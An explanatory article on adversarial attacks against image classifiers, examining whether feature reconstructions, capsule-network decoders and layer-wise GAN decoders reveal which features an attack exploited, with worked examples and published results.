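# Whether reconstructing an attacked input shows which features the attack exploited

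## Adversarial examples and how an input is reconstructed from a network's features

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a photograph a label such as "panda". The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small for people to notice could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. Researchers are still working on why this happens. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses nearly the same definition.

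One way to try to explain a particular attack is to examine the network's internal features. Before a network labels an input, it turns the input into a long list of numbers, and there are methods for turning such a list back into a picture. Suppose someone attacks a photograph of a panda, the network labels it "gibbon", and the picture decoded from its internal numbers has a gibbon's face. Whether this shows that the attacker added gibbon features to the photograph depends on how the attack works and how the picture is decoded.

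### Building an attack

The original image is x, the source class is its true class, and the target class is the wrong class that the attack leads to. The attacker adds a perturbation, a pattern of small changes to the pixels, within a size limit, epsilon (ε). In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than ε. An attack is any procedure that searches within this limit for a perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image.

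The simplest procedure in wide use is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It relies on the loss L, the number that training drives down and that is large when the network's output fits the label y badly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a change would raise the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

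x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

To reach a chosen target class t, the attacker instead subtracts the signed gradient of the loss for t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes this variant alongside the original. In the demonstration that made the method famous, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to make GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a panda as a gibbon. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images.

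Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α instead of one large one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is the clipping after each step, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats FGSM as the one-step case of this procedure. It also reports PGD runs on single images from 100,000 random starting points within the limit. The runs ended at very similar losses, but their final perturbations were far apart, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. So one image can have a great many attacks that are about equally strong but have little in common pixel by pixel. They may still exploit the same property of the image, but comparing pixels won't show whether they do.

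Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the total changes by ε·m·n. The limit ε stays fixed while n runs into the thousands, so many invisible changes add up to one large change in the output.

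"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests an attack on a linear model (logistic regression) that tells 3s from 7s. We know exactly how the attack works in this case, because the best perturbation is the sign of the model's weights. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but when printed as an image, it showed nothing that a person would connect with 3s or 7s. A feature here means any property of the input that a network's numbers respond to, whether or not people can see it.

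### From features back to pixels

A network's representation of an input x at a given layer is the set of numbers it computes there, written z = Φ(x). Researchers often choose the layer just before the output, because the predicted class depends on the image only through the numbers at that layer. Inversion, or reconstruction, means producing an image from z alone to find out what z contains.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, do this by search. Given the representation of an image x₀, they look for the image x that minimises

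‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent, much as PGD does. The distance term favours images whose representation is close to the target. The image prior, R(x), penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. The priors used here are crude. One keeps pixel values within a normal range, and another, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

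Reconstruction methods need a prior because the distance term alone does not determine an image. A classifier does not need to keep information that is irrelevant to the class. The representation is invariant to any difference between inputs that z does not record, so all images that differ only in such ways share one z. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) found several such images by repeating the search from different noise. For a photograph of a monkey, searches using the deep layers of one network produced images with duplicated parts at various positions and scales, including an eye about 20% larger than the real one. The network represented these images and the photograph almost identically.

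The prior influences the reconstruction most in the deep layers, where one would most like to trust the picture. In the deep layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, a much stronger prior hardly changed how well the reconstruction matched z. Yet in a small study with 13 participants, strongly regularised images were the easiest to understand for those layers, so the prior made them legible, rather than a closer match to z.

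The 2014 paper addresses how a representation can be invertible when imperceptible noise can change the predicted class. Its explanation is that adversarial noise is a fine-grained pattern "very unlikely to occur in natural images". Total variation, in the form these searches mostly use, penalises fine-grained patterns, so a search with this prior is biased against reconstructing the noise the attacker added.

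The alternative is to train a decoder, a network that learns from many pairs of images and representations to turn the representation back into the image. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, train theirs to minimise the squared difference between the true pixels and the decoded ones. The best possible answer under that rule has an exact form:

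f(z) = E[ x | Φ(x) = z ]

The decoder learns to output the average of all natural images that could have produced the features z, weighted by how common they are. The average is sharp where those images agree and blurred where they differ, so the blur gives a rough measure of invariance. The decoder needs no separate regulariser R(x), because it learns a prior from its training images. In one experiment, the decoder was trained to output colour images from simple hand-designed features, which contained no colour because they were computed from greyscale versions of photographs. The prior supplied the colour, which was often correct for sky, sea, grass and trees and occasionally wrong.

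The two methods can also give different results for the same layer. From the upper layers of AlexNet, the decoder recovered the colours and rough positions of objects, while search-based reconstructions were sharper but had lost both. The decoder's results show that the network keeps colour information, although a reader who saw only the search-based images would infer that it is discarded.

### A worked example

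This simplified example uses invented numbers. An image has one visible patch and 100 faint pixels. Its class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the patch always equals y. Each faint pixel has mean 0.02y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so one faint pixel alone gives almost no information about the class. The representation z is the sum of all 101 values, and the classifier predicts the sign of z.

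For a typical image of class +1, z is 1 + 100 × 0.02 = 3. The noise gives z a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier errs on about one clean image in 740. Now an attacker lowers each faint pixel by 0.06, well within the noise, and leaves the patch alone. The sum falls by 6, from 3 to −3, and the label flips. (This is the ε·m·n of Goodfellow and colleagues, with 0.06, 1 and 100 for the three factors.)

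Given z = −3, a least-squares decoder draws the patch as −1, because natural images with that value belong to class −1 rather than class +1 by roughly 66 million to one, and all of those class −1 images have a patch of −1. The faint pixels have to supply the remaining −2, so the decoder draws them at −0.02 each. The resulting image is exactly the average member of class −1. Its most conspicuous feature is a reversed patch, even though the attack did not change the patch.

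Searching from the clean image for the nearest image with z = −3, with no prior term, gives a different result. Every value has the same influence on the sum, so gradient descent lowers all 101 of them equally, by 6/101, or about 0.059. Starting from a blank image instead produces a uniform grey.

| Image | Patch | Average faint pixel | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +1 | +0.02 | +3 |
| Attacked | +1 | −0.04 | −3 |
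| Decoder's reconstruction | −1 | −0.02 | −3 |
| Search from the clean image | +0.941 | −0.0394 | −3 |
| Search from a blank image | −0.0297 | −0.0297 | −3 |

The same z yields two different accounts of the attack. The decoder's picture suggests that the attacker reversed the patch, while the search from the clean image suggests that he darkened everything a little. The search comes close to the truth here, but only because the attacker happened to spread the change evenly. If he had lowered ten of the faint pixels by 0.6 each and left the other ninety alone, z would again be −3 and the search would return the same image. The decoder's picture would be accurate if the attacker had reversed the patch and lowered each faint pixel by 0.04, which would also give a z of −3. Neither method can distinguish these attacks, because both work from z, which is the same in every case.

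The set-up is artificial, but it resembles a model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) also describe. In that model, one value agrees with the class 90% of the time and many others correlate with the class only weakly, yet a classifier does better with the weak values than with the strong one. The 2018 paper also found that an ordinarily trained classifier gives weight even to pixels that correlate very weakly with the class. Properties that are useful on ordinary images but easy for a small perturbation to reverse are called non-robust features.

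The starting image also affects the reconstruction. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues took pairs of unrelated photographs and adjusted one until its representation nearly matched that of the other. With standard classifiers, the adjusted image often still looked like the photograph it started from. Robust classifiers, which are trained on adversarial examples to resist them, behave differently. This procedure is an inversion by search, but it is also an attack, because a small change to one image gives it nearly the same representation as another.

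### Two questions and three tests

The decoder's picture shows what the attacked representation now resembles. An ordinary image of class −1 produces z = −3, so the decoder outputs such an image. But many input patterns lead to the same z, so the picture doesn't show which one moved the representation there.

Subtracting the clean image from the attacked one gives the exact perturbation, but that may reveal little. In the digits case, the full perturbation was visible and meant nothing to a viewer. Subtracting a reconstruction from the image it came from is no better. In *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2018) considered using that difference to find which pixels had contributed to a prediction, but rejected it as too noisy because neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture could get quite different scores.

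Three tests bear on whether a reconstruction explains an attack.

The **round-trip test** feeds the reconstruction back into the network and checks whether it gives the same representation, or at least the same label. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran both checks in their 2016 paper. With a suitable setting, they could keep the error in the representation between 10 and 20% even at AlexNet's deepest layers, and in most cases over 80% of the reconstructions kept the original's label. A decoder's reconstruction may fail the test because it is an average of images that share z, and in a network with non-linear layers that average need not have the same z. A reconstruction that fails is a poor guide even to what the representation resembles. In the worked example, though, every reconstruction passes, including the one with the wrong patch.

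The **control test** compares the attacked image's reconstruction with reconstructions of three kinds of image: clean images of the target class, naturally misclassified images, and the original image with a random perturbation the same size as the attack. The random perturbation should have little effect, because random changes mostly cancel out while an attack's changes add up. In the example, random steps of plus or minus 0.06 typically shift z by 0.6, while the attack shifts it by 6. The example's reconstruction fails the test because a clean image of class −1 with z = −3 gives exactly the same decoded picture as the attacked image, so nothing in the picture is specific to the attack.

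Controls also matter when a reconstruction shows no sign of an attack, because it can look like the clean photograph even when the features have changed. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports reconstructions from VGG19, an older image classifier, after its features were perturbed directly. Reconstructions from early and middle layers stayed faithful to the original image even when the perturbation was substantial, though the experiment did not use adversarial images.

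The **intervention test** adds or removes the supposed feature and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. In the example, it shows that the attack exploited the faint pixels rather than the reversed patch. If the reversed patch were what fooled the classifier, painting it onto the clean image should flip the label, but z only drops from 3 to 1 and the label stays +1. Raising the faint pixels of the attacked image by 0.06 brings z back to 3.

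Showing that an attack exploited a feature requires a change in the classifier's output, not just in the decoded picture. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) trains a decoder for modern image encoders such as CLIP and shows that rotating the features in a controlled way systematically shifts the colours in the reconstruction. This is good evidence about how the encoder stores colour, but to show that an attack had exploited colour, someone would have to change the colour in the attacked image, run the model again and check whether it classifies the image correctly.

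## Capsule networks that redraw the image from the predicted class

A capsule network trains its classifier and decoder together, whereas the methods described so far train a separate decoder to turn a finished classifier's representation back into pixels. The capsule network's decoder also uses only the features of the class the network predicts. If the network labels an attacked picture of a 4 as a 3, the decoder redraws the input from the features for "3". Between 2018 and 2020, a group of researchers, several of them at Google Brain, detected attacks by comparing the input with the redrawn picture. They then argued that attacks on capsule networks reveal something about the features these networks use.

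### Capsules, pose parameters and masking

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, define a capsule as a group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The length of the vector represents the probability that a certain thing is present in the image. Its direction represents the thing's properties, such as slant or thickness, and later papers call these numbers pose parameters. Their network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, ends in ten capsules of 16 numbers each, one capsule per digit. Each capsule in the layer below casts a "vote" for each digit capsule, which is a prediction of what that capsule's vector should be. A procedure called routing gives more weight to the votes that agree. If s is the weighted sum of the votes for one digit, the capsule's output is

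v = ( ‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²) ) · s / ‖s‖

This "squashing" keeps the length between 0 and 1 and leaves the direction alone. The longest of the ten vectors gives the predicted class.

A mask sets 144 of the decoder's 160 inputs to zero, leaving only the 16 numbers for one class. That class is the correct one during training and the predicted one afterwards. Training minimises the squared pixel error, as with the least-squares decoder in the previous section, so the redrawn image tends towards an average of the training digits of that class with similar pose parameters.

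Sabour and colleagues changed one of the 16 numbers at a time and looked at the decoded digit. One number almost always controlled the digit's width, and others controlled stroke thickness or the size of the loop of a 6. The pose parameters therefore look like readable features, which would be useful for explaining an attack. But the predicted label depends only on the lengths of the ten vectors, so if the winning vector turns but keeps its length, the decoder draws a different-looking digit and the label stays the same.

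This readability does not require capsules either. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, added the parts of a capsule network one by one to an ordinary convolutional network. Squashing and redrawing the image from a single class's features made the individual numbers readable, while routing made them less readable.

### Detection by reconstruction distance

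Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, turned the decoder into an alarm, and Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, tested it more fully. The network classifies the input x as f(x), and the decoder redraws it from that class's capsule. The detector then measures the Euclidean distance between the two pictures:

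d(x) = ‖ r(v_f(x)) − x ‖₂

Here r is the decoder. If d(x) exceeds a threshold θ, the detector flags the image as adversarial. The researchers set θ at the 95th percentile of the distances for clean validation images, so the detector wrongly flags about 5% of clean images, and the threshold does not depend on any particular attack.

The earlier worked example, with one visible patch and 100 faint pixels, shows why this can work. The decoder redrew the attacked image with the patch reversed, which misrepresented the attack but helps detection by increasing the distance between the image and its redrawing. A typical clean image lies about 1.0 from its redrawing because of noise in the faint pixels, and the 95th percentile is about 1.1. The attacked image lies about 2.2 from its redrawing, so the detector flags it. Nearly all of the excess comes from the patch, which the attacker did not change,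 so someone who used the largest mismatch to locate the attacker's changes would look in the wrong place.

Qin and colleagues compared the capsule network (CapsNet) with two convolutional networks that had the same number of parameters. CNN+CR divides its last hidden layer into one group of neurons per class and passes only the predicted class's group to the decoder. CNN+R passes the whole layer. For each attack, the researchers report a success rate and an undetected rate. The success rate is the percentage of attacked images that the network assigns to the target class. The undetected rate is the percentage of attacked images that are both assigned to the target class and below the detection threshold.

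Targeted PGD on MNIST, with ε at 0.3, gave 86/0 for the CapsNet and 100/0 for CNN+R, so the detector caught every successful attack on both networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation by Euclidean length that produces the target class, showed a difference in detection, with 99/2 for the CapsNet and 100/47 for CNN+R.

The detector may partly be picking up noise. The decoder draws clean digits, so any speckle the attacker adds counts towards the distance, whatever the predicted class. If PGD moved all 784 pixels by 0.3, its perturbation would have a Euclidean length of 8.4. In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) measured an average length of 1.82 for Carlini-Wagner perturbations on an MNIST capsule network. In an earlier test with FGSM, Frosst and colleagues found that the detector flagged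 perturbed images whether or not the label had changed.

The detector also flags images that nobody has attacked. Qin and colleagues tested it on Corrupted MNIST, a set of distorted digits that people can still read. The CapsNet misclassified 12.1% of the digits with added Gaussian noise and 91.0% of those with inverted brightness, and the detector flagged essentially all of these errors. The researchers consider this a strength because a warning about any strange image is useful. For the control test, though, a large distance shows only that the image is unlike what the decoder draws for the predicted class.

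The redrawings of attacked images also vary. When Frosst and colleagues attacked a 6 and a 9 to make the network classify them as 1s, the decoder drew something closer to a 1 both times. For other FGSM attacks in the same paper, none of the ten capsules produced a recognizable digit. In an example from *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020), the network labelled an attacked 4 as a 3, the decoder redrew it from the capsule for 3, and the network labelled the redrawing as a 4. Each redrawing differs from its input, which is enough for detection, but each would lead a viewer to a different conclusion about the attack.

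Sabour and colleagues show a handwritten 5 that their network misread as a 3 without any attack. The decoder drew a plausible 5 from one capsule and a plausible 3 from another, and they write that this explains how the network confuses the two digits. That seems fair for an ambiguous digit, but the attacked 6 was clear to a person, and the 1 drawn from it doesn't show which pixels misled the network.

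### An attack that also lowers the reconstruction error

An attacker who knows about the detector can aim at it as well. The reconstructive attack of Qin and colleagues alternates two steps, both within the usual limit ε. In its untargeted form, where any wrong class will do, the steps are:

δ ← clip_ε( δ + c·β · sign(∇ L(f(x+δ), y)) )

δ ← clip_ε( δ − c·(1−β) · sign(∇ ‖r(v_f(x+δ)) − (x+δ)‖₂) )

Here δ is the perturbation and c is the step size. The first step is ordinary PGD, and the second moves the image closer to the decoder's redrawing. β sets the balance between the two steps, and the researchers tuned it for each network and dataset to make the attack as strong as possible. The table gives the success and undetected rates they reported, in percent, for targeted attacks on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers.

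| Dataset | Attack | CapsNet | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 86/0 | 95/0 | 100/0 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 99/2 | 89/8 | 100/47 |
| MNIST | Reconstructive | 50.7/33.7 | 98.6/68.1 | 95.5/71.2 |
| SVHN | PGD | 84/46 | 99/90 | 100/86 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 100/90 | 99/93 | 100/94 |
| SVHN | Reconstructive | 82.0/79.2 | 99.0/97.9 | 99.5/99.3 |

On MNIST, the second step lowers the attack's success rate against the CapsNet from 86% to 50.7%. On SVHN it barely lowers the success rate, and about 97% of the successful attacks also escape the detector. The CapsNet has the lowest undetected rate in every row except PGD on MNIST, where all three networks tie at 0. On SVHN, its lead over the better of the two convolutional networks is 40 percentage points under PGD, about 19 under the reconstructive attack and only 3 under Carlini-Wagner.

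The reconstructive attack removes most of the mismatch between the image and its redrawing, yet the network still gives the wrong label. The mismatch is therefore a frequent by-product of attacks, but an attack can work without it.

### The claim that attacks come to resemble the target class

Qin and colleagues also wanted to "diagnose" the attacks, so they ran the reconstructive attack on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and recorded the success rate for every pair of source and target class. For the CapsNet, the rate varied widely and was high mostly where the two classes look alike, such as shirts and T-shirts. It varied much less for the two convolutional networks. In a random sample of undetected attacks on SVHN with 0 as the target class, many of those made against the CapsNet looked like a 0, which rarely happened with the convolutional networks. Frosst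 and colleagues had seen something similar in 2018, when they attacked clothing images to make them count as trousers. Only the capsule network's attacks resembled trousers, and none of them turned a shoe into trousers.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the features of capsule networks are "more aligned with human perception". If they are right, a person can see in the attacked image itself which features the attacker needed.

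The evidence is weaker than the conclusion requires. The researchers judged both kinds of resemblance by eye, with no numerical measure of how similar two classes are, and they call these studies qualitative. The class-by-class comparison is also affected by how often the attack succeeds. On the clothing images, it succeeds against CNN+R more than 90% of the time, which leaves little room for variation between pairs. Against the CapsNet it succeeds about half the time, and a weak attack would flip the easiest pairs first even if the network used features unfamiliar to people.

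The sample of zeros has a different weakness, which is that the resemblance could come from the decoder rather than from anything the classifier responds to. The second step of the reconstructive attack pulls the image towards what the decoder draws from the capsule for 0, and the decoder learned to draw zeros from that capsule. CNN+CR partly addresses this, because it faced the same attack with the same kind of mask and its images mostly kept their original look. But its decoder may be less strict, and able to draw a passable 4 from the features for 0. Plain PGD against the CapsNet would be a better control, but the published sample includes plain PGD only against CNN+R.

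Attacks that ignore the decoder show that a capsule classifier responds to things people can't see, so such a control would probably find this too. Michels and colleagues trained capsule networks on four datasets and fooled them with invisible changes, using the Carlini-Wagner attack and two others that aim only at the label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average perturbation of 0.23 for the capsule network, compared with 0.37 for a convolutional one. In *CapsAttacks*, Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019) misled capsule networks with imperceptible changes to traffic signs, even without access to the networks' internals. Where attacks become visible, it is probably because the attacker also has to get past the detector.

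### Asking people what the attacked images show

The follow-up, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, aims to make attacked images resemble the attack's target class. It calls an attack "deflected" if the image looks like that class to a person, because the network's label is then correct and the image is hardly adversarial any more.

The new network adds two checks to the distance threshold. One flags an image if another class's capsule gives a closer redrawing than the predicted class's capsule does. The other, the round-trip test, feeds the redrawing back into the network and flags the image if the label changes. In an ordinary capsule network on CIFAR-10, the label changed for 33.46% of clean test images, so the new network is trained with an added loss that penalises such changes. Its consistency on clean images is therefore little evidence of how faithful its redrawings would be without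 that training.

They also wrote a new attack, CC-PGD, designed to evade both the added round-trip check and the distance check. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, 28.9% of these attacks succeeded undetected. Attacks designed against two rival detection methods got through 97.8% and 98.4% of the time.

In the human study, Amazon Mechanical Turk workers named the digit in 1,500 SVHN images, some clean and some attacked with ε at 16/255. Five people labelled each image, and the researchers used the images on which all five agreed. Some attacks were black-box, meaning here that the attacker built them on a substitute network with the same architecture. People gave the target label to 69.7% of the black-box attacks that fooled the capsule network and escaped detection, and to 14.3% of successful black-box PGD attacks on a plain convolutional network.

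This is much better evidence than the researchers' own impressions, and it confirms that the resemblance is real for many of these images. It does not show where the resemblance comes from, because the two sets of attacks differed in both the network and the filtering. The convolutional network had no decoder or detector, so nothing removed its attacks that still looked like the original digit. The capsule attacks had all passed three checks, each of which favours images close to a drawing of the target class, and few attacks passed all three. Before any detection, black-box PGD succeeded against the capsule network 28.7% of the time and black-box CC-PGD 37.0% of the time, so at most about a quarter of all attempts could have produced an image that people read as the target.

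The paper reports that white-box attacks, where the attacker knows the network's parameters, produced images that resembled the target class less often than black-box attacks did. This counts somewhat against the idea that the network relies on the features humans use, since an attacker who knows the network well is better at finding ways around them. On CIFAR-10, even with ε raised to 25/255, the attacked images did not reliably resemble the target class, although they were harder to identify than the clean ones.

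When an attack turns a 4 into something everyone reads as a 0, the features are visible, but the network is right to read a 0. The errors that need explaining are the undetected images that still look like a 4. The detector catches images that differ too much from their redrawings, so the redrawings of these images must be close to them in pixels. They probably also look much like a 4, and so don't show why the network reads a 0.

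### Attacking the votes

The later work that comes closest to an intervention test examines the capsule network's internal votes rather than its reconstructions. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) recorded the votes that lower capsules cast before and after a PGD attack on CIFAR-10. After the attack, most votes for the true class were nearly at right angles to that class's output vector, so they hardly counted, and votes for the strongest wrong class had grown. If the votes are what matters, attacking them directly should work better than attacking the final output. Using PGD on the votes instead of the final output lowered the network's accuracy from 17.3% to 4.83%.

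This prediction about the network's output came true, but it concerns a stage of the computation rather than a feature of the image. It doesn't show whether the votes changed because of a stroke, a texture or a feature no one has named. None of these papers reports removing a supposed feature from an attacked image to check whether the correct label comes back.

The vote attack casts more doubt on the class-by-class comparison. Gu and colleagues suspect that routing hides gradients from the attacker, which would make ordinary attacks on capsule networks look weaker than they could be. When they combined the vote attack with the reconstructive one, the untargeted result on MNIST rose from 77.2/57.8 to 93.4/67.1. A pair-by-pair count with this stronger attack would show whether success still depends on how alike the two classes look. They did examine undetected images made with 0 as the target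 class. Some had visibly turned into a 0, but others, especially large digits and those with thin strokes, had not.

One of their results also fits poorly with the original ones. For plain untargeted PGD on MNIST, with no attempt to fool the detector, they report 77.9/33.1, where Qin and colleagues reported 99/0. Differences in training or in the attack's settings could explain the gap, but with a third of all attacks going undetected in their test, the zeros in the original MNIST results are hard to rely on.

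### Limits of pixel distance, and newer detectors

Qin and colleagues name two limits of their method. First, Euclidean distance between pixels is only a rough measure of similarity. It works tolerably on digits, but two detailed photographs can show the same thing and still be far apart pixel by pixel. Second, the decoder has to redraw the whole picture from the features of one class. In a photograph of a dog on a beach, most of the pixels belong to the beach, and they say that reconstructing a whole ImageNet photograph from a class encoding "seems misguided". *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* partly addresses this second limit by adding separate capsules for the background.

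More recent research uses reconstruction error to tell AI-generated images from real ones. *Detecting AI-Generated Forgeries via Iterative Manifold Deviation Amplification* (2026) lists several such detectors and proposes one in which the detection task guides the reconstruction. In one common design, a generative model reconstructs the image, and a small error counts as a sign that the image is fake.

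These detectors are also vulnerable to attack. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that tiny perturbations reduce their accuracy to near chance, and that neither adversarial training nor purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image first, solves the problem. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, tested three detectors on images from three generators. Imperceptible changes raised the reconstruction error enough for fakes to pass as real, and attacks made for one detector also worked on the others. These attacks increase the distance between an image and its reconstruction, whereas an attack on a capsule network has to reduce it. Like any other network output, this distance depends on the pixels, and a perturbation too small to see can raise or lower it.

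## Decoding an attacked image layer by layer: digits, faces and a cat

A capsule network's decoder works from the last layer, where the classification is already wrong. Decoding the earlier layers as well might show where the wrong class first appears. In 2020, two groups tried this on ordinary classifiers, and in both cases the decoded pictures changed gradually with depth. An attacked 0 turned into a 6, a woman's face gained a beard, and a Siamese cat became a mountain lion. The two groups trained their decoders in very different ways, which affects how much the pictures reveal about the attacks.

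### A generator for each layer

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, trained a separate image generator for each layer of a classifier. They call the method InterpretGAN, after the generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, a generator G makes images while a second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell them from real ones. G usually starts from random numbers, but here it starts from l, the classifier's representation of an input x at the chosen layer. The two networks compete over

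V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(l)))]

which D tries to raise and G tries to lower. With this objective alone, G could draw any realistic digit for any l. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a second term:

min_G max_D V(D, G) − λ I(G(l), f(x))

Here f(x) is the label the classifier gave the input, I is the mutual information, which measures how much the generated image reveals about that label, and λ is a weight, set to 1. Mutual information is too hard to compute during training, so they maximise a lower bound on it:

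I(G(l), f(x)) ≥ E[log p(f(x) | G(l))] + H(f(x))

The first part is the log of the probability that the classifier assigns, for the generated image, to the label it gave the input. The second part, the entropy of the labels, does not depend on G, so in practice G is rewarded when the classifier gives the generated image the same label as the input.

Unlike the decoders trained on squared pixel error, G is trained without a term that compares its image with the input. Zheng and colleagues left this term out because they wanted to see only the features that matter for classification. In one unattacked photograph, a woman's hat turned into hair as they decoded deeper layers. In another, the microphone in front of a man's face disappeared within the first two blocks of layers, and G filled in the rest of the face. They conclude that the classifier filters out irrelevant features. That may be true,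 but neither term in G's loss rewards it for reproducing the hat from the input, so the hat could disappear from the decoded image while the classifier's layers still encoded it.

### Digits and faces

For digits, Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier with four convolutional and three fully connected layers on MNIST and attacked it with 40 steps of untargeted PGD at ε = 0.3. Images decoded from deeper layers looked more like the wrong class. An attacked 0 was decoded as a 6 that kept most of the 0, and an attacked 7 was decoded as a 3 that looked like a curved version of the 7. They infer that although the attack changes only pixel values, it also changes features inside the network related to the position of strokes.

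Zheng and colleagues also counted which labels the classifier gave the attacked digits. It labelled 39.3% of attacked 0s as 6 and 39.5% of attacked 7s as 3. They suggest that moving existing strokes into a new digit is easier than creating one by changing pixel values alone. Some of the other counts fit this idea, since 77.0% of attacked 3s became 5s and 53.5% of attacked 4s became 9s. But 43.5% of attacked 0s became 2s or 5s, which share less of their outline with a 0. These counts come from the classifier's labels and would be the same without any generator. They support the claim that look-alike classes are often easy targets, but they don't show that the attack moves strokes.

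The face experiment used VGG16, trained to label celebrity photographs as male or female, with an ε of only 2/255. In one attacked photograph of a woman, the eyes and nose changed first, then a beard appeared, and in later layers her long blond hair became short and black. In an attacked photograph of a man, the eyes, lips and make-up changed in the shallow layers, and the hair grew longer in the last two convolutional blocks. Zheng and colleagues conclude that attacks tend to alter local features in early layers and global ones, such as hair and background, in later layers.

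They support this with example faces but don't count how often each feature changes at each layer. The task also has only two labels, so every successful attack on a photograph of a woman changes the label to "male". A generator trained on celebrity photographs then has to produce a believable male face, and beards and short hair are common among men in those photographs. The reconstruction may therefore show a beard even if the attack didn't change any feature related to beards.

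### Scoring layers by re-classifying the pictures

Zheng and colleagues then fed the decoded images back into the classifier. They write Accᵢ for the share of images decoded from layer i of attacked inputs that still get the true label. The vulnerability of a layer is the drop in accuracy from the layer before it:

Vulᵢ = Accᵢ₋₁ − Accᵢ

For the first layer, the score is 1 − Acc₁. *Understanding and Diagnosing* computes the scores for a standard MNIST classifier and a robust one. The table gives the paper's figures in percent. "Conv" marks a convolutional layer and "FC" a fully connected one.

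| Layer | Standard: accuracy | Standard: score | Robust: accuracy | Robust: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 95.1 | 4.9 |
| Conv2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 94.0 | 1.1 |
| Conv3 | 21.6 | 4.7 | 93.9 | 0.1 |
| Conv4 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 92.6 | 1.3 |
| FC1 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 90.1 | 2.5 |
| FC2 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 90.0 | 0.1 |
| FC3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 89.5 | 0.5 |

They single out Conv1, Conv2, Conv4 and FC1 as the vulnerable layers and suggest these lose the most information. Conv2 and Conv4 include max pooling, which keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values. Under attack, a different value became the largest in 40.9% of cases in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second.

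They therefore predicted that average pooling, which uses all four values, would make a network more robust. When they retrained the robust MNIST classifier with average pooling, its accuracy rose from 89.33% to 91.56% under the 40-step attack and from 81.98% to 87.48% under a 100-step attack. On CIFAR-10, two larger networks gained about one to two percentage points. These results support the idea that max pooling makes these networks easier to attack. They support the explanation less strongly, because average pooling also reduces every four values to one. They also don't show whether the decoded pictures are accurate.

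### Why the generator has to draw the wrong class

At FC3, the representation consists of little more than the classifier's scores for the ten digits. If an attack has made 6 the highest score, G is trained to produce an image that the classifier labels as 6 and D classifies as a real digit. An ordinary 6 meets both criteria, whatever the attacker did to the pixels. Because G is trained to match the classifier's label, its picture of the wrong class isn't independent evidence about the attack.

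For example, images decoded from the robust classifier's last layer get the true label 89.5% of the time, close to the classifier's own accuracy of 89.33% under the same attack. The scores in each column add up to the error rate at the last layer, which is 96.5% for the standard classifier and 10.5% for the robust one. They therefore divide the attack's total success among the layers, but whether they divide it correctly is still an open question.

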